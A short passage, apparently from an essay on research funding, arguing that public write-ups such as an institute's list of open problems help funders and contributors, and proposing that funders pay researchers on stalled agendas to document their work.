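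Public writing also affects who gets money. The institute's list of open problems let hundreds of strangers see where they could contribute and let funders judge whether an application was relevant. A group with an equally sound idea but no such list would have been much harder to fund. When a stalled agenda has left little in writing, a funder can offer its researchers a month's pay to describe the problem and what they have tried, then read their account and decide whether to rescue or close the agenda.
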